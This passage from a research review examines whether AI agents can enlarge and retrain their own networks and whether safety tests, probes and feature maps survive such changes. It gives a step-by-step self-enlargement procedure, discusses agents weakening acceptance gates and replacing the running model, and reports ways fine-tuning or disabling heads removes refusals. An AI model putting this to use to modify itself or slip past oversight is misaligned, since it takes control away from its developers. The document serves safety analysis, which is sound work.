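With u = (1, 0) and α = 0.1, this shrinks the first row of W by 10% and leaves the rest unchanged. The best session raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Many of the model's failures came from repeating itself until it reached the length limit. The edit made these failures less common, so much of the gain probably came from finishing answers rather than from new mathematical ability. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check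 on reserved problems. A 9-billion-weight model from the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Every edit kept the shape of the matrix, so the model added no heads. *Self-WSP* (2026) gives a similar task to a model with 0.8 billion weights and forbids architecture changes. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent with 27 billion weights changed one of its own attention layers without adding parts, and wasted fewer steps on its tasks.

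Combining the two experiments looks feasible. A model that can replace a matrix can also save a larger one. It could start the new head's output rows at zero and train the head, so it wouldn't need to design a useful one by hand, which is much harder than weakening one direction.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose an agent built on Meta's small model is trying to add one query head to each of the eight groups in every layer, for a total of 33.6 million new weights. It needs the checkpoint, the file of trained weights, and the configuration, a short file that lists the model's dimensions. The checkpoint takes up about 2.5 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

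The agent would need judgement to choose which layers get new heads and how many to add. It should first find out whether LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning is enough. If not, it could run a short fine-tuning trial and pick the layers whose weights change most, as Adila and colleagues did for feed-forward layers.

The weight edit is routine code. In each layer, the query matrix grows from 2,048 outputs to 2,560, and the output projection gains 512 rows of zeros. PyTorch stores these matrices transposed, so the output projection's new rows are columns in the file. The agent inserts each new head after the four old ones in its group and changes the head count in the configuration from 32 to 40. The configuration also has to set the head dimension to 64, because some software calculates it by dividing the width by the number of heads, which would now give 51.2. The agent can check its work by running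 the original and edited models on a few texts and confirming that the outputs match except for rounding.

Adding heads to only some layers takes more code, because standard software usually reads one head count for the whole model. Rivadeneira Quintero's enlarged models come with their own program file for this reason.

The agent then needs training text. It can sample from the original model to get some of the text needed to preserve old abilities, as Marek and colleagues did. Choosing new material is harder, and the most useful text may be private.

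The agent can start the training run with one command, but it needs processors to run it on. If training time scales in proportion to Meta's original run, 60 billion tokens would take roughly 2,500 hours on one H100 chip, and comparing several choices of layer would multiply that time. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general obstacle, since measuring one proposed change takes a full training run. Its method predicts most of the gains and runs only a few real tests.

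Evaluation is easy to automate, but someone has to decide how much loss of old ability is acceptable. The agent also shouldn't see the test questions. In Rivadeneira Quintero's experiment, file permissions kept the agent from reading them, and it could request only overall validation scores.

Finally, the new model has to replace the old one. A running model uses the weights in the processors' memory, so a new file on disk has no effect until a server loads it. The enlarged model also has to reprocess the text of any conversation in progress, because after training it would calculate different keys and values from the stored ones.

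| Step | Kind of work | What a hosted model normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Read the checkpoint and configuration | routine code | access to the files |
| Choose layers and number of heads | judgement | access to internal activations |
| Enlarge the matrices and check the output | routine code | a copy it can write to |
| Choose the training text | judgement | rights to private data |
| Train | routine code | processors and a budget |
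| Evaluate | routine code and judgement | access to the enlarged model |
| Replace the running model | routine code | control of the server |

A hosted model runs on a company's own servers, and users reach it through an interface. *MemCodex* (Wang and Liu, 2026) notes that such an interface exposes neither weights nor activations. When a hosted model writes code, the code normally runs on a separate machine that doesn't hold the model's weights. These restrictions come from the company's decisions about permissions, not from limits on the model's ability, and the company could give an internal agent the same access as its engineers.

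An agent running on an open-weight model can download its own checkpoint because the files are public. Fan and colleagues ran each of their most successful sessions in a few hours on a single processor. Hardware becomes the obstacle for the largest open models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. If another company runs the server, the agent can make an enlarged copy of itself but can't replace itself with that copy.

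### Editing weights without perceiving them

A model doesn't need to perceive its weights to extend its architecture, because they are numbers in a file that a program can change. Even at one token per weight, a full list of the weights in Meta's small model would be more than 9,000 times as long as the longest text the model accepts. But the code that appends a block of zeros needs only the file's location and the shapes of the matrices.

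More ambitious edits need more information, which the agent can get by measurement. *Self-WSP* gives the model summary statistics and a sample of the values in the matrices it selects. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the 27-billion-weight model compared its own internal vectors on different texts before deciding what to change. It used the same kind of tools a human researcher would, and had no special insight into itself.

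### Does a model need a complete description of itself?

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) seems to set a stricter requirement. It proves that a program capable of complete self-modification must contain a description of itself. "Complete" here means that the program can write any content into any part of its own source, leave the rest unchanged and keep this ability afterwards. The result also requires the program to be self-contained, so that nothing outside supplies its code, and to compute its own edits.

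The proof starts with an edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the program must output its entire source, so it needs access to a full description of itself. A finite program can't contain an exact copy of itself along with anything else, because the copy would be as long as the whole program, so it must store a compact description and the code that expands it. Quines, short programs that print their own source code, work this way.

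Self-extension doesn't meet these conditions. A model that adds a head changes a small part of its network, whereas the theorem concerns the ability to rewrite all of it. The model also gets its weights from an external file system. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exempt this case, saying that a model needs no internal self-description if an operator supplies its weights. They add that such a model isn't autonomous, which is fair because whoever controls the files can withdraw them, but this doesn't limit what the model can change while it has access.

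The proof also relies on the questionable assumption that a program has to reproduce everything it leaves unchanged. A program can edit part of a file in place without reading the rest.

The paper also makes the empirical point that there is no established evidence that deployed models have access to and control over their own weights. Four months later, Fan and colleagues published an experiment that gave a model this access and control through ordinary Python tools, though in a research setting and on a copy.

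### When is a change to oneself justified?

The strictest answer comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it proves mathematically that

$$u(\text{switch now})>u(\text{keep searching})$$

where u is the total reward it can expect in the future. The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the search might find later. Suppose switching now is worth 10, never changing is worth 9, and searching further is worth 12 because a better rewrite is likely to turn up. The machine waits, although switching now would be an improvement. If its axioms are consistent and its reward has a formal definition, every rewrite it makes is the best choice by its own measure.

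If a new head's output rows are zero, a developer can prove only that adding it leaves the model's predictions unchanged at first. That alone is a reason not to add the head, since the model would do more arithmetic for the same answers. Any benefit comes from training, and nobody can prove from axioms what a network will learn from a large body of text. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore uses benchmark tests instead of proofs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also show that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewritten program meets a performance target, although limited tests are still possible.

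Tests are also fallible, because an agent that tries many changes and keeps whichever score best may keep some that were only lucky. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when this selection undermines learning. It measures the capacity of a family of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. On a line, a rule with one cut-off can label two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus, as a quadratic rule can. In general, polynomial rules of degree d on a line have a VC dimension of d + 1.

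An agent that raises the degree whenever that improves the fit to its data can eventually fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict new examples well. Wang and colleagues call this the utility-learning tension, in which a change can raise the agent's score while weakening the conditions that let it learn reliably. They prove that the agent keeps its guarantee of learning from a limited sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of all the models it could reach under its rule for accepting changes. Architecture matters because it determines which predictors are possible, so adding heads without limit is like raising the degree without limit.

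Their remedy has two gates. The agent must stay within a capacity limit K that someone fixed in advance, and each change must lower the error on separate validation data by at least

$$2\varepsilon+\tau,\qquad \varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of validation examples, δ is the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails, and τ is a safety margin. With high probability, each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

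The rule is very hard to satisfy in practice. With K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.10 if a constant factor is ignored, so the error has to fall by more than 20 percentage points. If K were as large as the 33.6 million weights in the example above, reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 336 billion validation examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often generalise far better than such worst-case bounds predict. The theorem is a good argument against letting an agent enlarge itself indefinitely just because its test scores keep rising, but it doesn't rule out adding one head, or any number fixed in advance, because capacity then stays finite.

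The guarantee also fails if the agent can change the gates, and Wang and colleagues point out that an agent seeking higher utility may have a reason to weaken them. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude from their own theorems that a firm safety rule needs enforcement from outside, because a program that can rewrite all of its source can also rewrite any rule stored there. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises a related concern about human feedback, which may stop generalising if a model's capacity grows without limit. Current experiments already keep part of the check outside the agent. For example, *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) accepts an edit only if it passes a fixed external test on problems the editing model never sees.

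### Which model decides, and which one the tests describe

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. This question matters for self-extension mainly because the model that results from a change can behave differently from the model that approved it.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the model edited only a copy of itself, and each session began again from the original, so the unmodified model made every decision. In *Self-WSP*, by contrast, the model is told, "Adopted weights generate your next decision." If an edit damages the model's judgement but still passes the test, the damaged model chooses the next edit.

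The same distinction applies to test results. If the new heads start with zero output rows, earlier tests of the model's answers remain valid until training begins. After that, those results are for a different model, even if the name and nearly all the weights are the same.

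## What AI agents have achieved in designing and training networks

AI agents can run long series of architecture experiments with little human help, but in published work they nearly always design a small network separate from the model they run on. Much of this work follows autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026.

### One script, five minutes, keep or undo

Autoresearch gives an agent a script that defines a small language model and trains it from random weights. The agent reads the script and the earlier results, makes one change, and trains the model for five minutes. If the model predicts held-out text better than the best version so far, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the previous script. The agent may not change the data, the test or the time limit. It can run about 100 rounds overnight.

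The score is in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2\times\text{bytes per token}}$$

A loss of 3.2 per token, with tokens that average four bytes, gives 3.2 / (0.693 × 4), or about 1.15 bits per byte, where lower is better. Dividing by bytes prevents an agent from improving its score just by cutting the text into smaller tokens, which would lower the loss per token.

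Because the agent edits code, it can go beyond a fixed list of options. It can change the number of heads, make heads share keys and values, or write a new kind of layer. But it keeps only changes that help on their own. Suppose two changes would worsen the score by 0.002 and 0.001 separately but improve it by 0.010 together. The agent would undo each one after trying it, and would find the combination only if it happened to make both changes in a single edit.

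The five-minute limit also makes the loop favour small, fast designs, even when a larger one would overtake them within an hour, because larger models get through fewer training steps in that time. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, trained 20 designs for five minutes and again for two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If the scores are normally distributed, the five-minute runs would put about 70% of pairs in the same order as the two-hour runs, compared with 50% by chance. Short runs can therefore identify large improvements, but they are unreliable for small ones.

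Every round also starts from random weights, so the loop can test whether a network built with another head learns faster, but not whether a trained network would benefit from one. A developer could fix this by having the script load a trained checkpoint and adding perplexity on old text as a second score. The modified loop could then compare the head-adding methods described earlier using little compute.

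### Architecture or training settings?

An autoresearch agent changes the architecture and the training settings together, so its results don't show which of them mattered. Wijaya separated the two using 3,106 short training runs on a model with about 8.6 million weights and six layers of five attention heads each. All the runs used one modest graphics processor, and the project cost about $250.

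One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could change anything in the script. A second agent used the same language model but could change only settings such as the learning rate and batch size. A random search picked the depth, width, number of heads, activation function and attention type, but did not change those settings. Training once with the unchanged script gave the starting score. Wijaya ran each search three to five times on each kind of data, with about 100 experiments per search.

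The settings-only agent's best improvement over the starting score is the contribution of settings, and the unrestricted agent's further improvement is the contribution of architecture.

| Data | Total improvement, bits per byte | Share from settings | Share from architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | 0.030 | 19% | 81% |
| Drug-like molecules, written as strings | 0.010 | 151% | -51% |
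| Proteins | 0.010 | 6% | 94% |

On English, the score fell from 1.153 to 1.147 with changes to settings alone, and to 1.123 with changes to the architecture as well. On molecules, the settings-only agent did better than the unrestricted one (0.581 against 0.586), which is why its share exceeds 100%. Wijaya's explanation is that the starting architecture already suited such short, regular strings, so the unrestricted agent wasted experiments changing it. The protein shares mean little because the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

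The architecture share is the more reliable part of this split. Both agents had about 100 attempts and reported their best score on the same validation text, so both benefited from luck to a similar degree. The starting script's score came from a single attempt, which probably inflates the share from settings.

On English, the experiment's random search was not clearly worse than its language-model agent, though with only three random searches and five agent runs, a real difference would be easy to miss. The English result is decent evidence that changing the architecture helps a tiny model, but weak evidence that an agent is needed to choose the changes.

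The changes the agent found on English are also well known. Its best designs made all five query heads share a single set of keys and values, the extreme form of the sharing that most open models already use. Other useful changes included gated feed-forward layers. The agent had no instructions to try these in particular, but GPT-5.4's training data probably described them.

#### Did the designs transfer?

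The agents' best designs differed between the three kinds of data, probably because of what each agent happened to try first rather than because molecules and English need different architectures. Wijaya trained each design on the other kinds of data, and the design found on molecules did as well on English as the one found on English. Wijaya also tested 41 individual changes, and each worsened results by less than 1% when moved to other data.

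A limit of 1% is generous, though, when the gain on English was only 2.6%. The design made for proteins was 0.8% worse on English than the one made for English, a difference of about 0.009 bits per byte, or 30% of the gain. Trained weights transferred less well than designs. When Wijaya froze all the layers of a model trained on English and applied it to molecules, the score was up to 16% worse.

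### Ten weeks of experiments by one agent

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent a harder problem and much more time. Over about ten weeks and 2,400 hours of processor time, it designed an image classifier in which attention connects channels instead of positions. A channel is a map of where one feature appears in the image. The agent proposed each change, wrote the code, ran the experiment, recorded the result, and kept the change only if accuracy improved. The researchers chose the problem, decided when to move to harder images, and corrected or redirected the agent several times.

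On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. Nearly four fifths of that gain came from the first experiment, which added the feed-forward layer that a standard transformer already has. The starting design was therefore very weak, so the 27-point improvement is little evidence of the agent's inventiveness. The rate of progress after the first experiment is more informative.

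| Stage on CIFAR-10 | Experiments | Accepted | Average gain per accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First discoveries | 6 | 4 | 5.71 points |
| Tuning | 7 | 5 | 0.32 points |
| Plateau | 29 | 6 | 0.17 points |
| After new tools and instructions | 21 | 8 | 0.19 points |

During the plateau, the agent proposed plausible variations, but most failed. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave it access to research papers and code repositories, let it change the code more freely, and told it to base its ideas on earlier work. The share of experiments that changed code, and not just settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Accuracy rose about twice as fast per experiment as during the plateau, although each success was still small. Because the tools and instructions changed at the same time, nobody can tell how much the papers themselves helped.

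#### Why the agent stayed close to its last success

Having to keep or discard each change makes any agent cautious. Every experiment started from the current best design, so the agent couldn't develop two designs side by side or return to an abandoned one. Safdar and Saadeldin think this rule caused most of the caution they observed.

Some of the agent's preference for small changes seems to have come from the language model, however. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only small proposals for several rounds, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. Late in the project, the agent wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of layer, but it then proposed another variation of the existing one. In the last stage, on the much larger ImageNet collection, 18 experiments produced two accepted changes, and accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%.

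Several early decisions also turned out to be wrong at larger scale. For example, removing mixup, which trains on blends of two images, raised the small model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.68 points. With a model almost four times as large and images in 100 classes, adding it back raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent reconsidered such choices only after the researchers told it to. An agent that tests additions to a small model and then applies the best one to a large model could easily make the same mistake.

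The agent twice replaced a single attention head with several, and accuracy fell by 1.13 points and 0.36 points. It suggested that dividing the vectors among the heads left each with too little information to compare channels. Adding a complete head with its own weights is a different operation, so these results don't count against it. They show that the best number of heads depends on what the heads compare.

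This was one run by one agent, and no human researcher worked on the same problem for comparison. The plateau and the reversals at larger scale are still believable, because the selection rule and the short tests would tend to produce both.

### Searches that keep several designs

Two newer systems avoid the plateau by looking beyond the current best design. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model first designs a network for a task, then divides it into as many as 20 slots, with up to eight alternative parts for each. That allows up to 8²⁰ combinations, about a billion billion, of which a conventional evolutionary search tests at most 160.

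AgentNAS, a system by Jeong and colleagues, achieved the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from ordinary images to heart recordings. On CIFAR-100 its error was 15.5%, compared with 19.4% for the benchmark's expert design. On images projected onto a sphere, the language model's own design had an error of 45.1%, and the evolutionary search reduced it to 38.7%. On two other tasks the search brought no improvement. The language model's designs alone beat the best published result on ten tasks, so the language model contributed most of the success, but it stopped improving sooner than the search did. The main comparison ran each task only once, so the narrower wins could be luck.

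The second system, *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026), keeps a family tree of every design and scores each branch by the average of its best few designs. Suppose the designs in one branch score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and those in another score 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A greedy search would follow the first branch because it has the highest single score, and so would a search based on plain averages. Averaging only the best half of each branch favors the second, by 0.80 to 0.70, because it produces good designs more often and its low scores are ignored.

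Starting with no initial design, EvoTreeNAD reached an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, it beat greedy continuation and plain averaging. This comparison is more relevant here than the error rates because it supports the explanation that the keep-or-undo rule itself limits agents. Both systems worked on fairly small networks, mostly for images, and neither trained a large language model.

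### A result to disregard

*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) appears to go further, with an agent that learns from its own architecture research. It reports that reinforcement learning updated the agent after each experiment, and that the agent's best score over one night was 2.681 bits per byte, compared with 2.847 for a human-tuned baseline.

There are good reasons not to rely on this paper. It states that the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 with LoRA, but Anthropic has never released that model's weights, and the paper doesn't explain how the team got them. It also lists "Claude AI" as an author affiliated with DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic. The human baseline is implausibly bad. It has 124 million weights and trained for five minutes on an H100, yet its score is far worse than the 1.153 that Wijaya's much smaller model reached in the same time on a slower processor.

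The paper's arithmetic is also wrong. Its formula for the time saved by stopping bad runs early gives a factor of 1.52 with the numbers supplied, but the paper reports 1.35. The abstract mentions about 300 experiments overnight, while the results table mentions 101. Even if the experiment took place as described, the training would have changed the agent's existing weights and the architecture of a separate small model, without enlarging the agent itself.

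### How good are leading models at research?

Architecture search is only part of what a model would need to improve its successors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and the same coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments for every model, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and fine-tuning them, with a limit of 40 hours on one H100 processor.

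Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score the baseline reached in 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that, so newer models reach a good result much sooner. Their final scores relative to the experts, however, still double about every 14.6 months. This pattern resembles the quick start and early plateau in the small architecture studies, although the cause may be different.

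The tasks have clear scores and quick feedback, and Jaffe and Sherburn supply the problem. TasteVal doesn't test how well a model chooses which problem to solve, which is harder to measure because even experts often disagree about which project is better. Anthropic tried to measure this with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labeled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Another human researcher would agree with those labels an estimated 77% of the time.

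#### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The broadest evidence about real AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They estimated that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

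The interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's staff suggested that this last figure was lower because the benchmarks may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they were confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

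Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it took no payment for the work, so the estimate deserves more weight than a company's own claim.

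Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had described the model as far from substituting for the company's researchers and engineers, and had reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. The two documents conflict less than they seem to, because if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times, which is less than double. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the same evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The estimate is uncertain enough that either reading is possible.

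Measures of activity are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents have more than doubled the output of each Anthropic researcher. Kwa assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some colleagues disagree with the inference.

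### Has an agent enlarged its own model?

No published agent appears to have enlarged and retrained the model it runs on. In the studies with small networks, the agent ran on a very different model from the one it worked on. GPT-5.4 edited a network with 8.6 million weights, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed networks that had to fit on a processor with 11 gigabytes of memory.

Leading AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that in this work, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Neither this figure nor METR's estimate separates work on architecture from work on data, training methods and ordinary programming. Both are evidence that AI speeds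 up the development of leading models, but they don't show whether an agent has changed the architecture of one.

### How much of progress comes from architecture?

One can reasonably argue that even a very capable architecture agent would not matter much. Attention still uses almost the same formula as in 2017. The agents in these studies mostly rediscovered known techniques. A night of experiments on English text improved the score by 2.6%, and on molecules, tuning the settings worked better than redesigning the network. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that efforts like Karpathy's have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

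Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, replied that companies are now much closer to such leaps. The published experiments only modestly support this claim, but they show that the effect of architecture isn't negligible. Architecture accounted for most of the gain on English in Wijaya's runs, and Jeong and colleagues also found that their gains came mainly from architecture rather than the training recipe. Prediction scores also don't measure savings in speed and memory, such as those from sharing keys and values between heads.

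No study measures how much of the progress in leading models comes from architecture, and results from a network with 8.6 million weights can't answer that question. If the share is small, adding heads is unlikely to be an important way for a model to improve itself. But that would do little to ease worries about rapid self-improvement, because agents can also speed up progress through better data, training methods and code.

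## Whether safety tests and monitoring still hold after the architecture changes

If a new head's output rows start at zero, every test of the model's behaviour gives the same result just before and just after the head is added, apart from rounding. Any of those results may change after the first training step, whether the test is a mathematics exam or a check that the model refuses to help someone build a weapon.

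A few tests can give different results for an enlarged model even before it is trained further. Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model before testing it, to find out what a determined user could get from it. At that point the enlarged model gives the same answers as the original but has more weights to train, so the same fine-tuning may bring out more capability.

One training step changes the output only slightly, and a developer can put a limit on how much that matters by using the original model's saved answers from a test. The developer runs the enlarged model over them and adds up, token by token, the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. If D is the average total per answer, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

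$$|p_{\mathrm{new}}-p_{\mathrm{old}}|\le\sqrt{D/2}$$

where p is the share of answers with some property, such as being harmful. With answers of 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, D is 0.02 and the limit is 0.1. A model that used to give harmful answers 2% of the time could now give them up to 12% of the time. The real change will often be far smaller, but the limit covers only the prompts in that test. After more than a few steps, the developer might as well run the test again.

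### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Safety tests need repeating even when the new training data is harmless. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four chat models with one pass over harmless data on a single subject. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in refusal rate in percentage points.

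| Model | Refusals before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | -2.8 | -29.2 | -39.9 | -23.8 | -28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | -5.6 | -64.5 | -44.2 | -15.7 | -35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | -22.9 | -26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | -4.6 | -0.3 | -31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. The subject of the training data alone doesn't predict how much they fall, since training on code nearly eliminated refusals in one model and barely changed them in another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are unlikely to be due to chance.

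LoRA fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals even though it leaves the original weights frozen. A cautious developer adding heads would also freeze the original weights, but that is no reason to expect refusals to survive. Nobody seems to have tested whether training added heads removes refusals too.

Which test the developer repeats also matters. After medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But the share of its answers that used attributes such as sex or religion to justify lending decisions rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, an increase that a general safety test would have missed.

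Test settings can also affect measured safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) points out that even the generation temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, has a substantial effect. The developer should therefore test the original and enlarged models under identical settings instead of comparing a new score with a published one.

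Seth and colleagues could often restore refusals afterwards. One method raised the refusal rate of the smaller Llama model trained on code from 13.6% to 99.1%, well above where it started. But a higher rate isn't necessarily better, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Another repair method reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero, so a repaired model needs the full set of tests again.

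### Probes that read the residual stream

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal vector x at one layer and calculates a score, w · x + b, for some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. Adding a head with zero output rows leaves the residual stream unchanged, so the probe's score doesn't change either. If the old weights stay frozen, probes in layers below the lowest new head keep giving the same scores for the same text, however long the new heads train.

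In higher layers, the vectors shift. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) notes that developers normally have to retrain probes when they upgrade a model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured how much worse old probes perform without retraining. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then tested each probe on two successors of its model, a chat version and a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

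The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes stayed about as accurate. Their accuracy, measured as the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by between -0.011 and +0.027 on the successors. If only the rotation mattered, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or about 82 to 86% in the reasoning models. It actually kept 88 to 98%, probably because a probe ignores any movement at right angles to its weight vector w, and some of the rotation was in that direction.

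The alarm threshold carried over less well. With the threshold unchanged, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests on the base models, and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models. A probe can therefore rank requests about as well as before and still raise many more false alarms. The developer can reuse such a probe after checking it, but has to set the threshold again.

Whether a probe still works after a model changes also depends on where in the text it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship in six model families before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes that read the text itself transferred between versions with little loss, but those that read the position where the model forms its answer transferred only partly. A monitor for what a model is about to do reads near that position,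 so it probably needs retraining sooner than one that classifies the user's request.

### Maps of internal features

A feature dictionary, also called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable concept. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built dictionaries of 65,536 features for six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The dictionaries left about 7 to 8% more of the variation unexplained than they had on the base models. Most of this increase came from switching to chat text, and only 2 to 3% from the change of model.

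The features that were active changed much more. On tokens where the two models' vectors clearly differed, only 10 to 50% of the active features were the same. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, and the two lists shared only five features. Removing a direction rebuilt from the chat model's list cut the share of harmful requests that the chat model answered safely from nearly all to about 10%. Removing a direction rebuilt from the base model's list left that share at about 70%. An old dictionary may therefore still be usable even if an old list of the features that produce refusals is mostly wrong.

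Several rounds of training can add to the drift. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows models trained repeatedly on their own output. In Gemma, the dictionary's errors grew most in the deeper layers, although tests of individual features gave mixed results. A model that enlarged itself several times and replayed its own text each time to limit forgetting could have the same problem.

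All these studies changed a model's weights but not its architecture. A new head might write in directions that the old dictionary represents poorly. The developer can check this by measuring the dictionary's error on the new head's output alone.

### Heads that support or oppose refusal

In some models, refusal depends heavily on a few heads. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for the head that most affected Llama-2-7b-chat's response to each harmful request. Disabling that head, which holds 0.006% of the weights, raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 64%. Choosing the head separately for each request favours large effects. Making the head attend equally to all earlier tokens also did more damage than shrinking its output, so part of the effect may come from irrelevant information that the disabled head still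 writes to the residual stream.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how strongly each one writes along the refusal direction. This direction is the difference between a model's average internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Switching off about 50 of Llama-3's 1,024 heads led it to answer requests it had refused. They used only 50 test requests, and their ranking ignores sign, so a head that writes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that supports it. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) used random heads as a control in a different kind of model. Removing the heads it had linked to refusal reduced refusals significantly more than removing random ones.

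The closest evidence on what an added head could do by accident comes from existing heads that suppress refusal. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to track refusal in several reasoning models as they worked through harmful requests. In the models that behaved poorly, the probe predicted refusal through most of the written reasoning, but its score dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small set of these heads, mostly in deeper layers. Switching off about 3% of heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

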